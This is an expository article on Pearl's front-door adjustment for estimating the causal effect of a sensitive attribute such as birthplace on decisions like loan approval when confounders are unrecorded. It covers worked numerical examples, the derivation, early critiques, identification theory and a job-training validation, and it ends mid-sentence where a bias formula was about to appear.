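# Front-door adjustment for measuring the effect of a sensitive attribute when its confounders are unobserved

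## Why a gap between groups does not show what a sensitive attribute causes

Front-door adjustment estimates the effect of one variable on another from recorded data when the two share causes that nobody recorded. It uses a mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome. Judea Pearl presented the method in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995) as a general tool for the empirical sciences, and later researchers applied it to discrimination. In that work, the cause is a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age, religion or origin that someone suspects is a basis for unequal treatment. The outcome is typically a decision about a loan, a job or a university place.

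Most inquiries into discrimination start by comparing rates. Write A for the sensitive attribute and Y for the outcome, with Y=1 for a favourable decision. The raw gap is then

P(Y=1|A=1) − P(Y=1|A=0),

the difference between the share of favourable decisions in one group and the share in the other. The literature also calls it total variation or statistical parity difference. Anyone with the records can compute it, which is its great attraction, but what it means is another matter. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 34% of the women. Within single departments, as Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2022), in *Identifiability of Causal-based Fairness Notions*, recount, the rates were about the same, because women had applied more often to departments that turned most people away. The ten points are real. Whether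 any admissions committee treated women worse is a question about causes, and the ten points do not settle it.

### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram consists of variables and arrows, where A → Y means that A directly influences Y. No chain of arrows may return to its starting point, so no variable can cause itself. Including an arrow and leaving one out are both assumptions, but leaving one out is the stronger assumption because it rules out any direct influence.

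A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, imagine an employer suspected of favouring one political persuasion. Family wealth shapes political belief, and it also pays for the schools and courses that get people hired. Conservatives may then be hired more often than liberals even if the employer ignores politics. The diagram is A ← U → Y, where A is political belief, U is family wealth and Y is the hiring decision.

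A mediator M lies on the path from cause to outcome, A → M → Y. Department was a mediator at Berkeley because sex influenced where people applied, and that influenced their chances of admission. Association through a mediator is part of what A causes, but association through a confounder is not. People may still judge the mediated part differently. *Causal Humility* (2026), a paper on the authority of fairness claims, points out that one account may treat a variable as a legitimate mediator and another may treat it as a proxy for accumulated disadvantage.

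A collider is a common effect of two variables, as W is in A → W ← Y. It creates no association between its causes unless the analyst conditions on it or the data contain only cases with a certain value of W, which can happen without anyone choosing it. Binkyte and colleagues give an example in which the hiring data come from labour union records, and both liberals and people who get the job are more likely to join the union. In an extreme version, there are 100 applicants, 25 in each combination of liberal or conservative and hired or rejected, so politics makes no difference to hiring. Everyone joins the union except the rejected conservatives. The union's records then hold 50 liberals, half of them hired, and 25 conservatives, all of them hired. The employer looks heavily biased against liberals only because the rejected conservatives are missing from the records.

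These patterns combine into paths. A path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point, and it carries association only while it is open. A path without a collider is open until the analyst conditions on a variable in its middle, which means comparing only cases with the same value of that variable. A path with a collider starts out blocked, but conditioning on the collider or on one of its effects can open it, as *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains. Most of the paths that make the raw gap misleading are back-door paths, which begin with an arrow into A. The simplest is A ← U → Y.

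### A bank's loan decisions

Suppose an auditor has a bank's files on past loan applications. A=1 means the applicant was born abroad, M=1 that the applicant has a long domestic credit history, and Y=1 that the bank approved the loan. Some applicants come from wealthy families (U=1), which the loan officers could tell in conversation but never recorded. The causal graph has the arrows U → A, U → Y, A → M and M → Y. It has no arrow directly from A to Y because the officers respond to credit history and signs of wealth, but not to birthplace itself.

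Half of the applicants have wealthy families. Migration costs money, so 80% of the applicants from wealthy families were born abroad, against 20% of the others. A long domestic credit history is harder to come by for a newcomer: 30% of the foreign-born have one and 70% of the native-born. The chance of approval is

P(Y=1|M,U) = 0.15 + 0.5M + 0.3U.

With 1,000 applicants, this gives the following approvals.

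| | Born abroad | Born in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy family | 240 of 400 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Other family | 30 of 100 (30%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| All applicants | 270 of 500 (54%) | 280 of 500 (56%) |

The auditor has only the bottom row, where the raw gap is 0.54 − 0.56 = −0.02. Among applicants with the same family background, the bank approves the foreign-born 20 percentage points less often. They are 40 points less likely to have a long credit history, and a long history raises the approval rate by 50 points, so their approval rate is lower by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Family wealth hides nearly all of this difference from the auditor. The foreign-born are 60 points more likely to have family wealth, which raises the approval rate by 30 points and so offsets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 of the 0.20.

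### The total effect and back-door adjustment

Pearl's notation separates the two comparisons. P(Y=1|A=1) is the approval rate among people who happen to have been born abroad. P(Y=1|do(A=1)) is the rate that would obtain if everyone had been born abroad and everything that does not depend on birthplace had stayed as it was. On the diagram, do(A=a) means deleting every arrow into A and fixing A at the value a. The total effect is

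P(Y=1|do(A=1)) − P(Y=1|do(A=0)),

which is the part of the gap that A causes by any route. For the bank it is 0.45 − 0.65 = −0.20.

Nobody can assign a person's birthplace or race, and some statisticians doubt that a cause no one could manipulate has a well-defined effect. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that in structural models do(A=a) is an operation on the model and does not require a feasible experiment. Others instead study the effect of what the decision-maker perceives, for instance by sending out two résumés that are identical except for the name. This is a good experiment, but it leaves out any effect the attribute has before the application is made. Two matched applications to the bank above would fare equally well, since the officers do not react to birthplace, and the experiment would miss the whole 20 points that arise earlier, when newcomers fail to build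 up a credit history.

If the files did contain U, the auditor could get the total effect by back-door adjustment. This calls for a set of recorded variables that meets two conditions, which *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* states plainly: no member of the set is an effect of A, direct or remote, and the set blocks every back-door path from A to Y. In the lending example U alone qualifies, and the formula is

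P(y|do(a)) = Σ_u P(y|a,u) P(u).

The ordinary conditional probability, P(y|a) = Σ_u P(y|a,u) P(u|a), differs from back-door adjustment only in its weights. Among the foreign-born, the proportion from wealthy families is 0.8 and the proportion from other families is 0.2, so the raw approval rate is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.54. Back-door adjustment instead weights each family type by its share of all applicants, which is 0.5, and gives 0.45. For the native-born, the same change of weights raises the rate from 0.56 to 0.65.

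Adjusting for credit history (M) because the bank has it on file would be a serious mistake here. Among applicants with a long credit history, the bank approves 89% of the foreign-born and 71% of the native-born. Among those with a short one, it approves 39% and 21%. An analyst who controls for M would therefore report that the bank favours the foreign-born by 18 points. But conditioning on M blocks the only path by which A affects Y and leaves open the back-door path through family wealth.

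An analyst cannot tell from the estimates alone whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) uses data from 3,013 respondents to a health survey for England to compare HbA1c, a blood marker for diabetes, between people who did and did not meet the recommended level of physical activity. HbA1c was 2.7 mmol/mol lower in the active group. Adjusting for age, sex and education reduced the difference to 1.8, and a more flexible version of the same adjustment, with obesity added, reduced it to 1.5. If obesity is a confounder, 1.5 is the better estimate. If exercise lowers HbA1c partly by lowering weight, obesity is a mediator and 1.5 understates the effect. The estimate shrinks in either case, so the analyst has to use knowledge of the subject to decide whether to adjust for obesity. Ho adds that nobody can prove that an observational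 study has accounted for every confounder.

### What could confound a sensitive attribute

Confounding is harder to picture for a characteristic that many people have from birth than for a drug that doctors give to their sickest patients, and much fairness research has assumed it away. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) found that almost all the models they reviewed treat the sensitive attribute as having no recorded cause and sharing no unrecorded cause with another variable. Those models also assume that the remaining background factors are independent of each other. Together, these strong assumptions make the groups comparable, as random assignment does for the arms of a clinical trial, so the raw gap equals the total effect.

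For several attributes the assumption is clearly wrong. People mostly take their religion from their parents and surroundings, which also affect their schooling and income. Money, education and war influence who migrates, and only those who migrate apply to a bank in the new country. Fawkes and colleagues remark that many disabilities could not be said to have a cause. That may be fair for some conditions present at birth, but people also acquire disabilities through dangerous work and illness, and poverty makes both more likely. Age depends only on when a person was born, but the circumstances in which people have children change over time, as do the schools and labour markets those children enter.

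The disagreement is about race. Park, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis*, include a variable for history in their diagram of racial differences in heart health, even though they observe that hardly any variables can be measured before a person's race and gender, which might suggest little confounding. By history they mean processes, including racism and sexism, that make Black Americans more likely than white Americans to be born into poor families. Fawkes and colleagues likewise note that in the United States and many other Western countries a child's race is associated with the family's education, its social and economic status and the neighbourhood of birth, and they decline to treat race as random in any population. Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health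 Inequalities*, say that socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race, while position in adulthood may mediate it.

Whether an analyst should remove the influence of parental poverty depends on what race is, which is disputed. If race is a trait of the individual, separable from the family's circumstances, then parental poverty only accompanies it, and the analyst should remove its influence as confounding. Most social scientists instead see race as a social category, defined in part by unequal resources. On this view, removing the influence of parental poverty removes part of what is being studied, and Fawkes and colleagues cite philosophers who doubt that a causal question about race is even well posed. Data cannot settle the dispute, so an analyst who includes or omits an arrow from parental circumstances to race is assuming one of these views.

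Sex comes closest to a natural experiment because it is almost random at birth, so comparing men and women across a whole population does estimate its total effect. But datasets about loans and admissions contain only applicants, and if both sex and other characteristics influence who applies, then being in the data is a collider. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of law school. If some men who applied had been born female, social pressure might have steered them away from law, and they would not be in the dataset. We therefore can't use the women who did apply to infer what those men would have been like as women.

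In the Adult dataset, a standard test case in fairness research, one can prove that the men and women are not comparable as they would be in a trial. The dataset consists of people from the 1994 United States census, and women entered it at only about 0.48 times the rate of men. If the two groups were comparable, no woman could have had more than a 0.48 chance of entering, whatever her recorded characteristics. But the compilers took everyone in the census who met fixed conditions, such as working at least some hours and earning more than 100 dollars a year, so women who met them had a chance of 1. Back-door adjustment cannot fix this, because the association comes from the selection itself and there is no common cause to adjust for.

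### Programs with recorded inputs, and people

How much hidden causes threaten an audit also depends on who or what made the decisions. In *Conscientious Classification*, d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019) consider a program that takes a fixed set of inputs, all available to the auditor. Nothing outside that set can affect the output, so the auditor can feed the program representative cases, invented if necessary, switch the sensitive attribute from one value to the other, and average the change in the output. This reasoning fails when the auditor has only a dataset of past decisions or does not know all the inputs. They warn that it often fails for programs too, for example when one of the inputs is a score that a manager gave after meeting the candidate.

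Suppose the bank replaces its loan officers with a program that uses only birthplace and credit history. Family wealth then no longer affects the decision directly. If wealth does not affect credit history either, no back-door path remains, and the raw gap in the program's approvals equals the total effect. But if rich parents also help their children build a credit history, the path A ← U → M → Y remains. Recording all of the program's inputs therefore rules out hidden direct causes of its output, but not hidden causes that the attribute shares with the other inputs.

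Unrecorded confounders are likely when people make the decisions. A loan officer hears an applicant's accent and learns that an uncle will guarantee the loan; a doctor sees how ill a patient looks. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) ask whether patients at equal risk have equal chances of treatment. An exact answer requires that no unrecorded factor influenced both the past decisions and the outcomes, and they write that this rarely holds. In data on Paxlovid, a drug against COVID-19, they could still establish that unrecorded confounders as strong as the important recorded ones would not explain the racial inequity in who received it. This result limits what confounding could explain but does not give the size of the effect.

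### What the approval rates leave open

The auditor's difficulty is one of identification. Makhlouf and colleagues informally describe a causal quantity as identified if it has the same value whichever causal model generated the data. More exactly, every model that fits both the recorded data and the assumed diagram must give the quantity the same value. If two such models give different values, no calculation on the data can show which is correct.

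Such models are easy to construct for the bank when only A and Y are on record. In each of the following models, half the applicants were born abroad and the approval rates are 0.54 and 0.56.

- In the model above, family wealth confounds A and Y, and the total effect is −0.20.
- In another there is no confounder. The bank approves 54% of the foreign-born and 56% of the native-born because of birthplace and what follows from it, and the total effect is −0.02.
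- In yet another the unrecorded factor is family debt, which 80% of the foreign-born and 20% of the native-born have. Writing D=1 for such debt, the chance of approval is 0.60 + 0.10A − 0.20D. Being born abroad now raises the chance of a loan, and the total effect is +0.10.

The two approval rates do not determine even the sign of the effect. Another million files of the same kind would make the estimates of 0.54 and 0.56 more precise, but all of these models would still fit equally well. An auditor who assumes there is no confounding implicitly picks the model with an effect of −0.02, and an auditor who suspects confounding but has no record of U cannot use the back-door formula. The bank's files also contain credit history, which the comparison of approval rates does not use. Front-door adjustment uses it to estimate the total effect by combining the effect of A on M with the effect of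 M on Y.

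## Pearl's 1995 criterion and how the formula is derived

Front-door adjustment replaces the comparison of approval rates with two others, one between birthplace and credit history and one between credit history and approval. Wealth does not directly affect credit history, so the 40-point difference in credit history between the foreign-born and the native-born is an effect of birthplace alone. Wealth distorts the second comparison, but only through birthplace, because applicants with short histories are more often foreign-born and the foreign-born more often come from wealthy families. The auditor can remove this distortion by holding birthplace fixed, since it is on file. Pearl proved a theorem stating when two such comparisons together give the total effect.

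### The three conditions

In the theorem, M may be one recorded variable or several. It meets the front-door criterion for the effect of A on Y if

- every directed path from A to Y, meaning a path whose arrows all point towards Y, passes through M (full mediation);
- no back-door path from A to M is open; and
- A blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

The total effect is then identified, and the front-door formula gives it:

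P(y|do(a)) = Σ_m P(m|a) Σ_a′ P(y|m,a′) P(a′).

Full mediation requires that birthplace affect the decision only through credit history. This condition fails if loan officers mark applicants down for a foreign accent. It also fails if newcomers find it harder to get a permanent job and the bank asks about it, because the job is then a second mediator. If the files record the job, the auditor can include it in M, but the formula cannot correct for an unrecorded mediator.

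The condition on A and M rules out an unrecorded common cause of birthplace and credit history, such as rich parents who help their children build up a credit history. Pearl requires "no back-door path" between A and M, which is slightly too strong, since his own diagram contains the back-door path A ← U → Y ← M. That path is harmless because the collider Y blocks it. Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, require only that no back-door path be open, and the proof uses only this weaker condition.

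The condition on M and Y allows the path M ← A ← U → Y, because the auditor can block it by comparing people with the same birthplace. It rules out common causes of credit history and approval that affect credit history other than through birthplace. For example, careful people might build up long credit histories and also make a good impression at the interview. This would be true wherever they were born, so comparing people with the same birthplace would not remove the distortion.

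Full mediation is the most essential of these requirements. Wu and Robeva prove that if A has any route to Y that avoids M, the formula is wrong for some data-generating process consistent with the diagram. They prove this by deleting every arrow except those on that route. M is then unrelated to both A and Y, so the formula reduces to P(y) for every value of a and gives an effect of zero even though A affects Y. They also show that the formula can hold in some diagrams that violate the two back-door conditions.

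### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts with the effect of A on M. Since no back-door path from A to M is open, the people who happen to have A=a show what M would be if everyone had A=a:

P(m|do(a)) = P(m|a).

For the effect of M on Y, the path M ← A ← U → Y is open until the analyst conditions on A. A is not an effect of M, and it blocks every back-door path from M to Y, so it meets the requirements for back-door adjustment. Adjusting for A gives

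P(y|do(m)) = Σ_a′ P(y|m,a′) P(a′).

Full mediation allows the analyst to chain the two. If everyone had A=a, M would take the value m with probability P(m|do(a)). A has no other way to affect Y, so Y then responds just as it would if someone had set M to m directly. Summing over the values of M,

P(y|do(a)) = Σ_m P(m|do(a)) P(y|do(m)),

and substituting the two earlier results gives the front-door formula.

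The chaining step contains two separate claims, which can be seen using Pearl's do-calculus. The do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do(·) as an equal one. Rule 1 adds or removes an observation that carries no information about the outcome. Rule 2 exchanges setting a variable for observing it, if no open back-door path leads from that variable to the outcome. Rule 3 adds or removes the setting of a variable that has no influence on the outcome. The analyst checks each condition on the diagram after deleting the arrows into any variable that the expression already sets. The front-door derivation uses only Rules 2 and 3.

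| Equality | Rule | Why it holds in the front-door diagram |
|---|---|---|
| P(m∣do(a)) = P(m∣a) | 2 | The collider Y blocks A ← U → Y ← M, the only back-door path |
| P(a′∣do(m)) = P(a′) | 3 | M is an effect of A, so setting M does not change A |
| P(y∣a′,do(m)) = P(y∣a′,m) | 2 | A blocks M ← A ← U → Y |
| P(y∣m,do(a)) = P(y∣do(m),do(a)) | 2 | Setting A removes U → A, which breaks the path from M to Y through U |
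| P(y∣do(m),do(a)) = P(y∣do(m)) | 3 | Once M is set, A has no route to Y |

The table also shows where the proof fails when a condition is not met. A direct arrow A → Y invalidates only the last equality. An unrecorded common cause V of A and M invalidates P(m|do(a)) = P(m|a). It also makes A a collider on the path M ← V → A ← U → Y, so conditioning on A, which should have removed the confounding between M and Y, opens that path.

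### The bank's figures

The auditor needs only birthplace, credit history and the decision. In the lending example, 1,000 applicants divide as follows.

| | Applicants | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Born abroad, long credit history | 150 | 89% |
| Born abroad, short credit history | 350 | 39% |
| Born in the country, long credit history | 350 | 71% |
| Born in the country, short credit history | 150 | 21% |

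Half the applicants were born abroad, so P(a′) is 0.5 for both groups. The inner sums are

- for M=1: 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.80;
- for M=0: 0.5 × 0.39 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.30.

These are the approval rates the bank would have if every applicant had a long history, or if every applicant had a short one. The outer sum weights them by how common long and short histories are in each group:

- P(Y=1|do(A=1)) = 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.45;
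- P(Y=1|do(A=0)) = 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.65.

The total effect is −0.20. Back-door adjustment gave the same three figures, but it required a record of family wealth.

The formula uses A in two ways. The a in P(m|a) is the value the auditor imagines giving to everyone. The a′ in the inner sum runs over the values that applicants really have, only to remove the confounding between M and Y. Using a in both places would give Σ_m P(m|a) P(y|m,a), which equals P(y|a). For the foreign-born, that is 0.3 × 0.89 + 0.7 × 0.39 = 0.54, the raw approval rate.

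The inner sum works without U because it can use birthplace instead. If wealth were recorded, the auditor would calculate the approval rate under do(M=1) by weighting the rates for wealthy and other families by their shares of all applicants, 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80. The inner sum also gives 0.80. Among the foreign-born, 80% come from wealthy families whether their credit history is long or short, because wealth is related to credit history only through birthplace. Among the native-born, the share is 20% in both cases. Weighting the two groups by their population shares therefore gives the population's share of wealthy families, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Pearl also derives the formula by writing down the full distribution with U in it and then eliminating U.

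Without the inner sum, the auditor would compare all applicants with long histories to all those with short ones. Their approval rates are 76.4% and 33.6%, a difference of 42.8 points, but the effect of a long history is 50 points. The comparison understates the effect because applicants with long histories are mostly native-born and so less often wealthy.

Statisticians had long warned against adjusting for variables that the cause affects, and Pearl acknowledged that his method appears to contradict them. The warning is about the standard adjustment, which would measure the effect of A by comparing people with the same value of M. Front-door adjustment instead measures the effect of A on M and the effect of M on the outcome.

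### Why every value of M must occur in every group

The inner sum uses P(y|m,a′) for every combination of mediator and group. If a combination never occurs, its approval rate cannot be estimated from the data. The formula therefore requires every combination to have a positive probability, a condition called positivity. Pearl's definition of identification considers only distributions that meet this condition, and Wu and Robeva assume it throughout.

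Suppose none of the foreign-born applicants had a long credit history and everything else about the bank stayed the same. The inner sum for M=1 would be 0.5 × 0.71 plus half of an unknown rate, so it could lie between 0.355 and 0.855. The total effect could then be anything from −0.39 to −0.04, even with unlimited data and all three conditions satisfied.

Positivity limits how closely the mediator may follow the attribute. A large effect of A on M makes M a more important part of the explanation, but it also leaves fewer people whose value of M is unusual for their group. We need those people to estimate the effect of M separately from A. If birthplace fully determined credit history, no data could separate the effect of a short history from the effect of the wealth that accompanies being born abroad.

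### The linear version

When the relationships are linear, the formula reduces to the coefficient of A in a regression of M on A, multiplied by the coefficient of M in a regression of Y on M and A. For the bank, the first coefficient is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The second is 0.5 because the difference is the same for both values of A (0.89 − 0.39 and 0.71 − 0.21). Their product is −0.20.

The regression of Y on M and A also gives A a coefficient, +0.18. A front-door analysis leaves it out of the effect, and the three numbers add up in an instructive way:

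−0.02 = −0.20 + 0.18.

The 18 points come from family wealth, but the analyst cannot tell from the data alone that they are due to confounding. The analyst attributes them to confounding because full mediation rules out the other explanation, that the officers favour people born abroad.

The simple product is exact here because a long history adds 50 points in both groups. If it added 40 points for the foreign-born and 60 for the native-born, the auditor would have to average the two, weighted by each group's share of all applicants. With equal groups the average is still 50. If only a fifth of the applicants had been born abroad, it would be 56, and the total effect would be −0.4 × 0.56 = −0.224. For a mediator with two values, the front-door formula is equivalent to multiplying this average by the effect of A on M, and it doesn't assume linearity.

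### Smoking, tar and cancer

In Pearl's example, A is whether a person smokes, M is the amount of tar in the lungs, and Y is lung cancer. U is a genotype that, according to some, both causes cancer and creates an inborn craving for nicotine. If smoking causes cancer only through tar, and the other two conditions hold, then records of smoking, tar and cancer are enough to measure the effect of smoking on cancer, even though nobody has observed the genotype.

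Pearl supplied invented figures for this example, which has no data in the 1995 paper, in his book *Causality* (2000). The blog post *Lies, Damned Lies, and Causal Inference* works through them. Half the people in the imaginary study smoke.

| | Share of the population | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers with tar | 47.5% | 85% |
| Smokers without tar | 2.5% | 90% |
| Non-smokers with tar | 2.5% | 5% |
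| Non-smokers without tar | 47.5% | 10% |

Cancer occurs in 85.25% of smokers and 9.75% of non-smokers, a raw gap of 75.5 points. Yet by the front-door formula, smoking slightly reduces the risk of cancer. In both groups, the cancer rate is 5 points lower among people with tar than among those without it, so the formula's inner sums are 0.45 with tar and 0.50 without. Smoking raises the chance of having tar from 5% to 95%. The cancer rate would therefore be 0.4525 if everyone smoked and 0.4975 if nobody did, which gives a total effect of −0.045.

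The post stresses that the data are fictional and adds that another causal diagram could easily lead to the opposite conclusion. The result depends heavily on full mediation, the assumption that smoking affects cancer only through tar. Among people with the same tar, the cancer rate is 80 percentage points higher for smokers than for non-smokers, and under this assumption the formula attributes the whole difference to the genotype. A reader who thinks that smoke might also harm the lungs in other ways has no reason to accept −0.045, and could instead attribute the 80 points to a direct effect of smoking.

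### The early critics

The journal *Biometrika* published Pearl's paper with a discussion by other statisticians and his reply. D. R. Cox and Nanny Wermuth doubted that the front-door criterion would often be useful. It requires that A affect Y only through M, and that an unobserved variable affecting both A and Y have no direct effect on M. They wrote that situations in which anyone could assume this with confidence "seem likely to be exceptional".

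Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin objected that Pearl had summed up the smoking example as if its only assumption were that smoking has no direct effect on cancer, when the diagram contains others. Those assumptions could fail if, for example, smokers are more likely to live in cities, where they take in tar from polluted air, or to spend time with other smokers and breathe their smoke. Pearl apologised for the terse summary but denied that the diagram hides these assumptions. He argued that wherever two variables have no link between them, a reader is prompted to ask whether the analyst has forgotten one.

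An analyst can see from a missing arrow which assumption to examine, and Imbens and Rubin could name the omitted causes quickly because the diagram showed where to look. But stating an assumption clearly does not make it more likely to be true, and Pearl himself wrote that observational data usually cannot test the assumptions in the diagram.

Paul Rosenbaum used data from the Coronary Drug Project, a randomised trial in which some patients were assigned clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood lipids, and others a placebo. In the clofibrate group, five-year mortality was 15% among patients who took the drug reliably and 25% among those who did not. Rosenbaum argued that if one draws the diagram as assignment → amount taken → survival, Pearl's theorem suggests that clofibrate prolongs life. But patients who took their placebo reliably also had lower mortality than those who did not (15% against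 28%), and total mortality was similar in the two arms.

Pearl replied that Rosenbaum had drawn the wrong diagram. The amount a patient takes and the patient's survival share unrecorded causes, so the conditions of the theorem fail. Pearl was right about the theorem. But the mistake is so plain because the trial had a placebo group, and an auditor of loan decisions has none. If careful people both build up credit and impress loan officers, then credit history and the loan decision share an unrecorded cause, just as the amount of clofibrate taken and survival do.

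Imbens returned to the smoking example in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) and diagrammed two further concerns. David Freedman's was that the smoking gene also affects tar deposits, and Imbens's own was that a hazardous workplace contributes to both tar and cancer. As *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) explains, a gene that influences smoking, the tendency to accumulate tar, and cancer would violate the criterion, and so would the workplace, even if it were unrelated to smoking.

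A violation need not make the answer useless. Suppose that wealthy parents do help their children build up a credit history, so that wealth raises the chance of a long one by 20 points, while birthplace still lowers it by 40:

P(M=1|A,U) = 0.6 − 0.4A + 0.2U.

The true total effect is still −0.20. The front-door formula now underestimates the effect of A on M, at −0.28, and overestimates the effect of M on Y, at about 0.54, so it returns −0.15. The raw gap in this version is +0.04, so the front-door answer is wrong by 5 points and the raw gap by 24. With other numbers, the raw gap could be the more accurate of the two, and the auditor cannot tell from the files which case applies.

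Imbens also compares the criterion with instrumental variables, a method economists use much more often. An instrument is a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. The usual example is assignment in a drug trial, which affects survival only through the drug taken. The front-door criterion similarly assumes that A affects Y only through M, with A in the role of the instrument and M in the role of the treatment. Imbens expects this assumption to be just as controversial. The criterion also requires that M and Y have no unmeasured confounders. However, *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) points out that it identifies the effect without the further structural restrictions that instrumental-variable methods typically need. The same paper says the criterion has received little attention mainly because of doubts about its assumptions.

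### Attributes that nobody can set

In two of the 1995 comments, Freedman and James Robins questioned the treatment of variables that nobody can manipulate as causes. Freedman's example was asking what a woman would have earned as a man. Robins objected that Pearl's model treats every variable in the diagram as manipulable, whereas his own required this only of the treatments under study. He added that his criticism did not apply to the graphical rules, which he called "remarkable and path-breaking" and which hold without Pearl's stronger assumptions. The dispute therefore does not affect the front-door formula. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) later compared the two approaches in detail, along with two others. But Robins's model still requires a manipulable treatment, so it does not help an analyst who makes sex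 or race the treatment.

In part of his reply to Freedman, Pearl wrote that if age is truly beyond manipulation, then whatever determines it lies outside the model, so no arrow enters it and P(y|do(a)) equals P(y|a). Front-door adjustment is then unnecessary because there is no confounding to correct.

He also argued that employment discrimination cases concern the employer's awareness of a person's sex, which one can manipulate in practice. On this view, credit history can't be the mediator because it already exists when the loan officer forms an impression of the applicant. The mediator would have to come between the impression and the decision, for instance a risk score the officer assigns after the interview.

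### When any formula exists

In 1995 Pearl did not know whether his three rules could derive every identifiable effect, so an analyst who failed to find a derivation could not be sure that none existed. Work between 2002 and 2006 settled the question.

Jin Tian and Pearl took the main step in 2002. They sorted the recorded variables into groups, placing two variables in the same group if an unrecorded common cause links them, directly or through a chain of such links. In the front-door diagram U links A and Y, so the groups are {A, Y} and {M}. The distribution of the recorded data then splits into one factor for each group:

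P(a,m,y) = P(m|a) × [P(a) P(y|m,a)].

Setting A to a leaves the factor for M unchanged. In the factor for A and Y, the mechanism that produced A no longer matters, so summing over the values of A gives Σ_a′ P(a′) P(y|m,a′). Multiplying the two factors and summing over M gives the front-door formula, without a search for the right sequence of rules.

Tian and Pearl also proved that the effect of a single variable on all the other recorded variables together is identifiable exactly when no chain of unrecorded common causes connects that variable to one of its own direct effects. Birthplace meets this condition because its only direct effect is credit history, and it shares an unrecorded cause only with approval.

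In 2006 Ilya Shpitser and Pearl completed the theory with an algorithm for any set of causes and outcomes. Given a diagram, it returns either a formula or a hedge, a structure that proves no formula exists. Roughly, a hedge is a set of variables that includes the cause and is connected through unrecorded common causes, and that contains a smaller set, without the cause, connected in the same way. Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta obtained equivalent results in the same year. Wu and Robeva summarise these results as showing that every identifiable effect can be derived by a finite sequence of do-calculus steps and ordinary probability calculations.

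Software now performs this check. In pyAgrum's *Smoking (chapter 5)*, a worked example for a programming library, the user enters a diagram in which smoking directly affects lung cancer and a hidden gene affects both. The program returns "Hedge Error" and gives no estimate. The example then uses the front-door diagram, with tar between smoking and cancer. These algorithms need the complete diagram, and Wu and Robeva note that such detailed knowledge is rarely available. Short criteria like the front-door therefore remain useful even though a general algorithm exists.

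The front-door diagram has no slack. Pearl had already noted in 1995 that one more arrow, or one more unrecorded common cause, between any two of its recorded variables makes the effect of A on Y unidentifiable. For the bank, let family wealth play no part at all and let the loan officers favour people born abroad:

P(Y=1|M,A) = 0.21 + 0.5M + 0.18A.

This model produces the same four approval rates, 89%, 39%, 71% and 21%, and the same credit histories, but its total effect is −0.02 rather than −0.20. The files fit both models equally well, so the auditor can reject this one only by knowing that the officers do not respond to birthplace.

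## The first tests on real data: job training and shared rides, 2017 to 2024

The data used to compute a front-door estimate cannot confirm it, so a proper test needs an independent answer to the same causal question, preferably from a randomised experiment. The National JTPA Study included such an experiment to evaluate a United States job training programme set up under the Job Training Partnership Act. It also collected data on people who were eligible for the programme but did not take part. In 2017, Glynn and Kashin used the study in *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators* to see how close front-door adjustment comes to the experimental result.

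### Dropouts as the comparison group

The treatment A is signing up for the programme, the mediator M is showing up for the training, and the outcome Y is 18-month earnings. Men who sign up may differ from other eligible men in ways that also affect earnings, and front-door adjustment should remove this confounding. Of the adult men who signed up and were accepted, 42.7% never enrolled.

Nobody could take the training without signing up, so one combination of A and M never occurs and positivity fails. The formula therefore cannot give the effect of signing up on everyone. It can still give the effect on the people who did sign up, which is

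E[Y|A=1] − Σ_m P(m|A=0) E[Y|m,A=1],

where E stands for an average. The first term is what these people earned. The second estimates what they would have earned if they had not signed up, by giving them the values of M found among people who did not. For the foreign-born applicants at the bank, the same calculation is 0.54 − (0.7 × 0.89 + 0.3 × 0.39) = −0.20.

In the training study M is always 0 for people who did not sign up. The sum then reduces to the average earnings of the dropouts, and the effect becomes

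P(M=1|A=1) × (E[Y|A=1,M=1] − E[Y|A=1,M=0]).

The front-door estimate is the difference in earnings between attendees and dropouts, multiplied by the share who attended. It came to $1,375 for adult men, which implies that attendees earned about $2,400 more than dropouts. Glynn and Kashin plot the experimental estimate as a line on a chart without giving its dollar value. The front-door estimate was a little above that line and inside the experiment's 95% confidence interval, although it uses no data on anyone outside the programme.

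Back-door adjustment did worse than front-door adjustment. Glynn and Kashin compared the two methods for men who were or had been married, using 12 sets of recorded characteristics drawn from age, race, training site and earlier earnings. The back-door estimates, which used eligible men who had not taken part as controls, were too low without earlier earnings and too high with them. The front-door estimates varied little and were closer to the experimental result every time. Earlier research on the same study found that matching participants to these controls came close to the experimental result only when it used detailed job and earnings histories.

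### How large the bias is

The dropouts were not a perfect stand-in. People who show up are probably more diligent than people who sign up and stay away, and diligence also raises earnings, so M and Y share an unrecorded cause. Glynn and Kashin (2018), in *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding*, argue that the method can be useful even when its conditions fail, and derive formulas for its bias that one can set beside those for back-door adjustment. Glynn and Kashin (2013) had given a simple version in a conference talk, for an unrecorded U with two values and a programme that nobody can enter without signing up:

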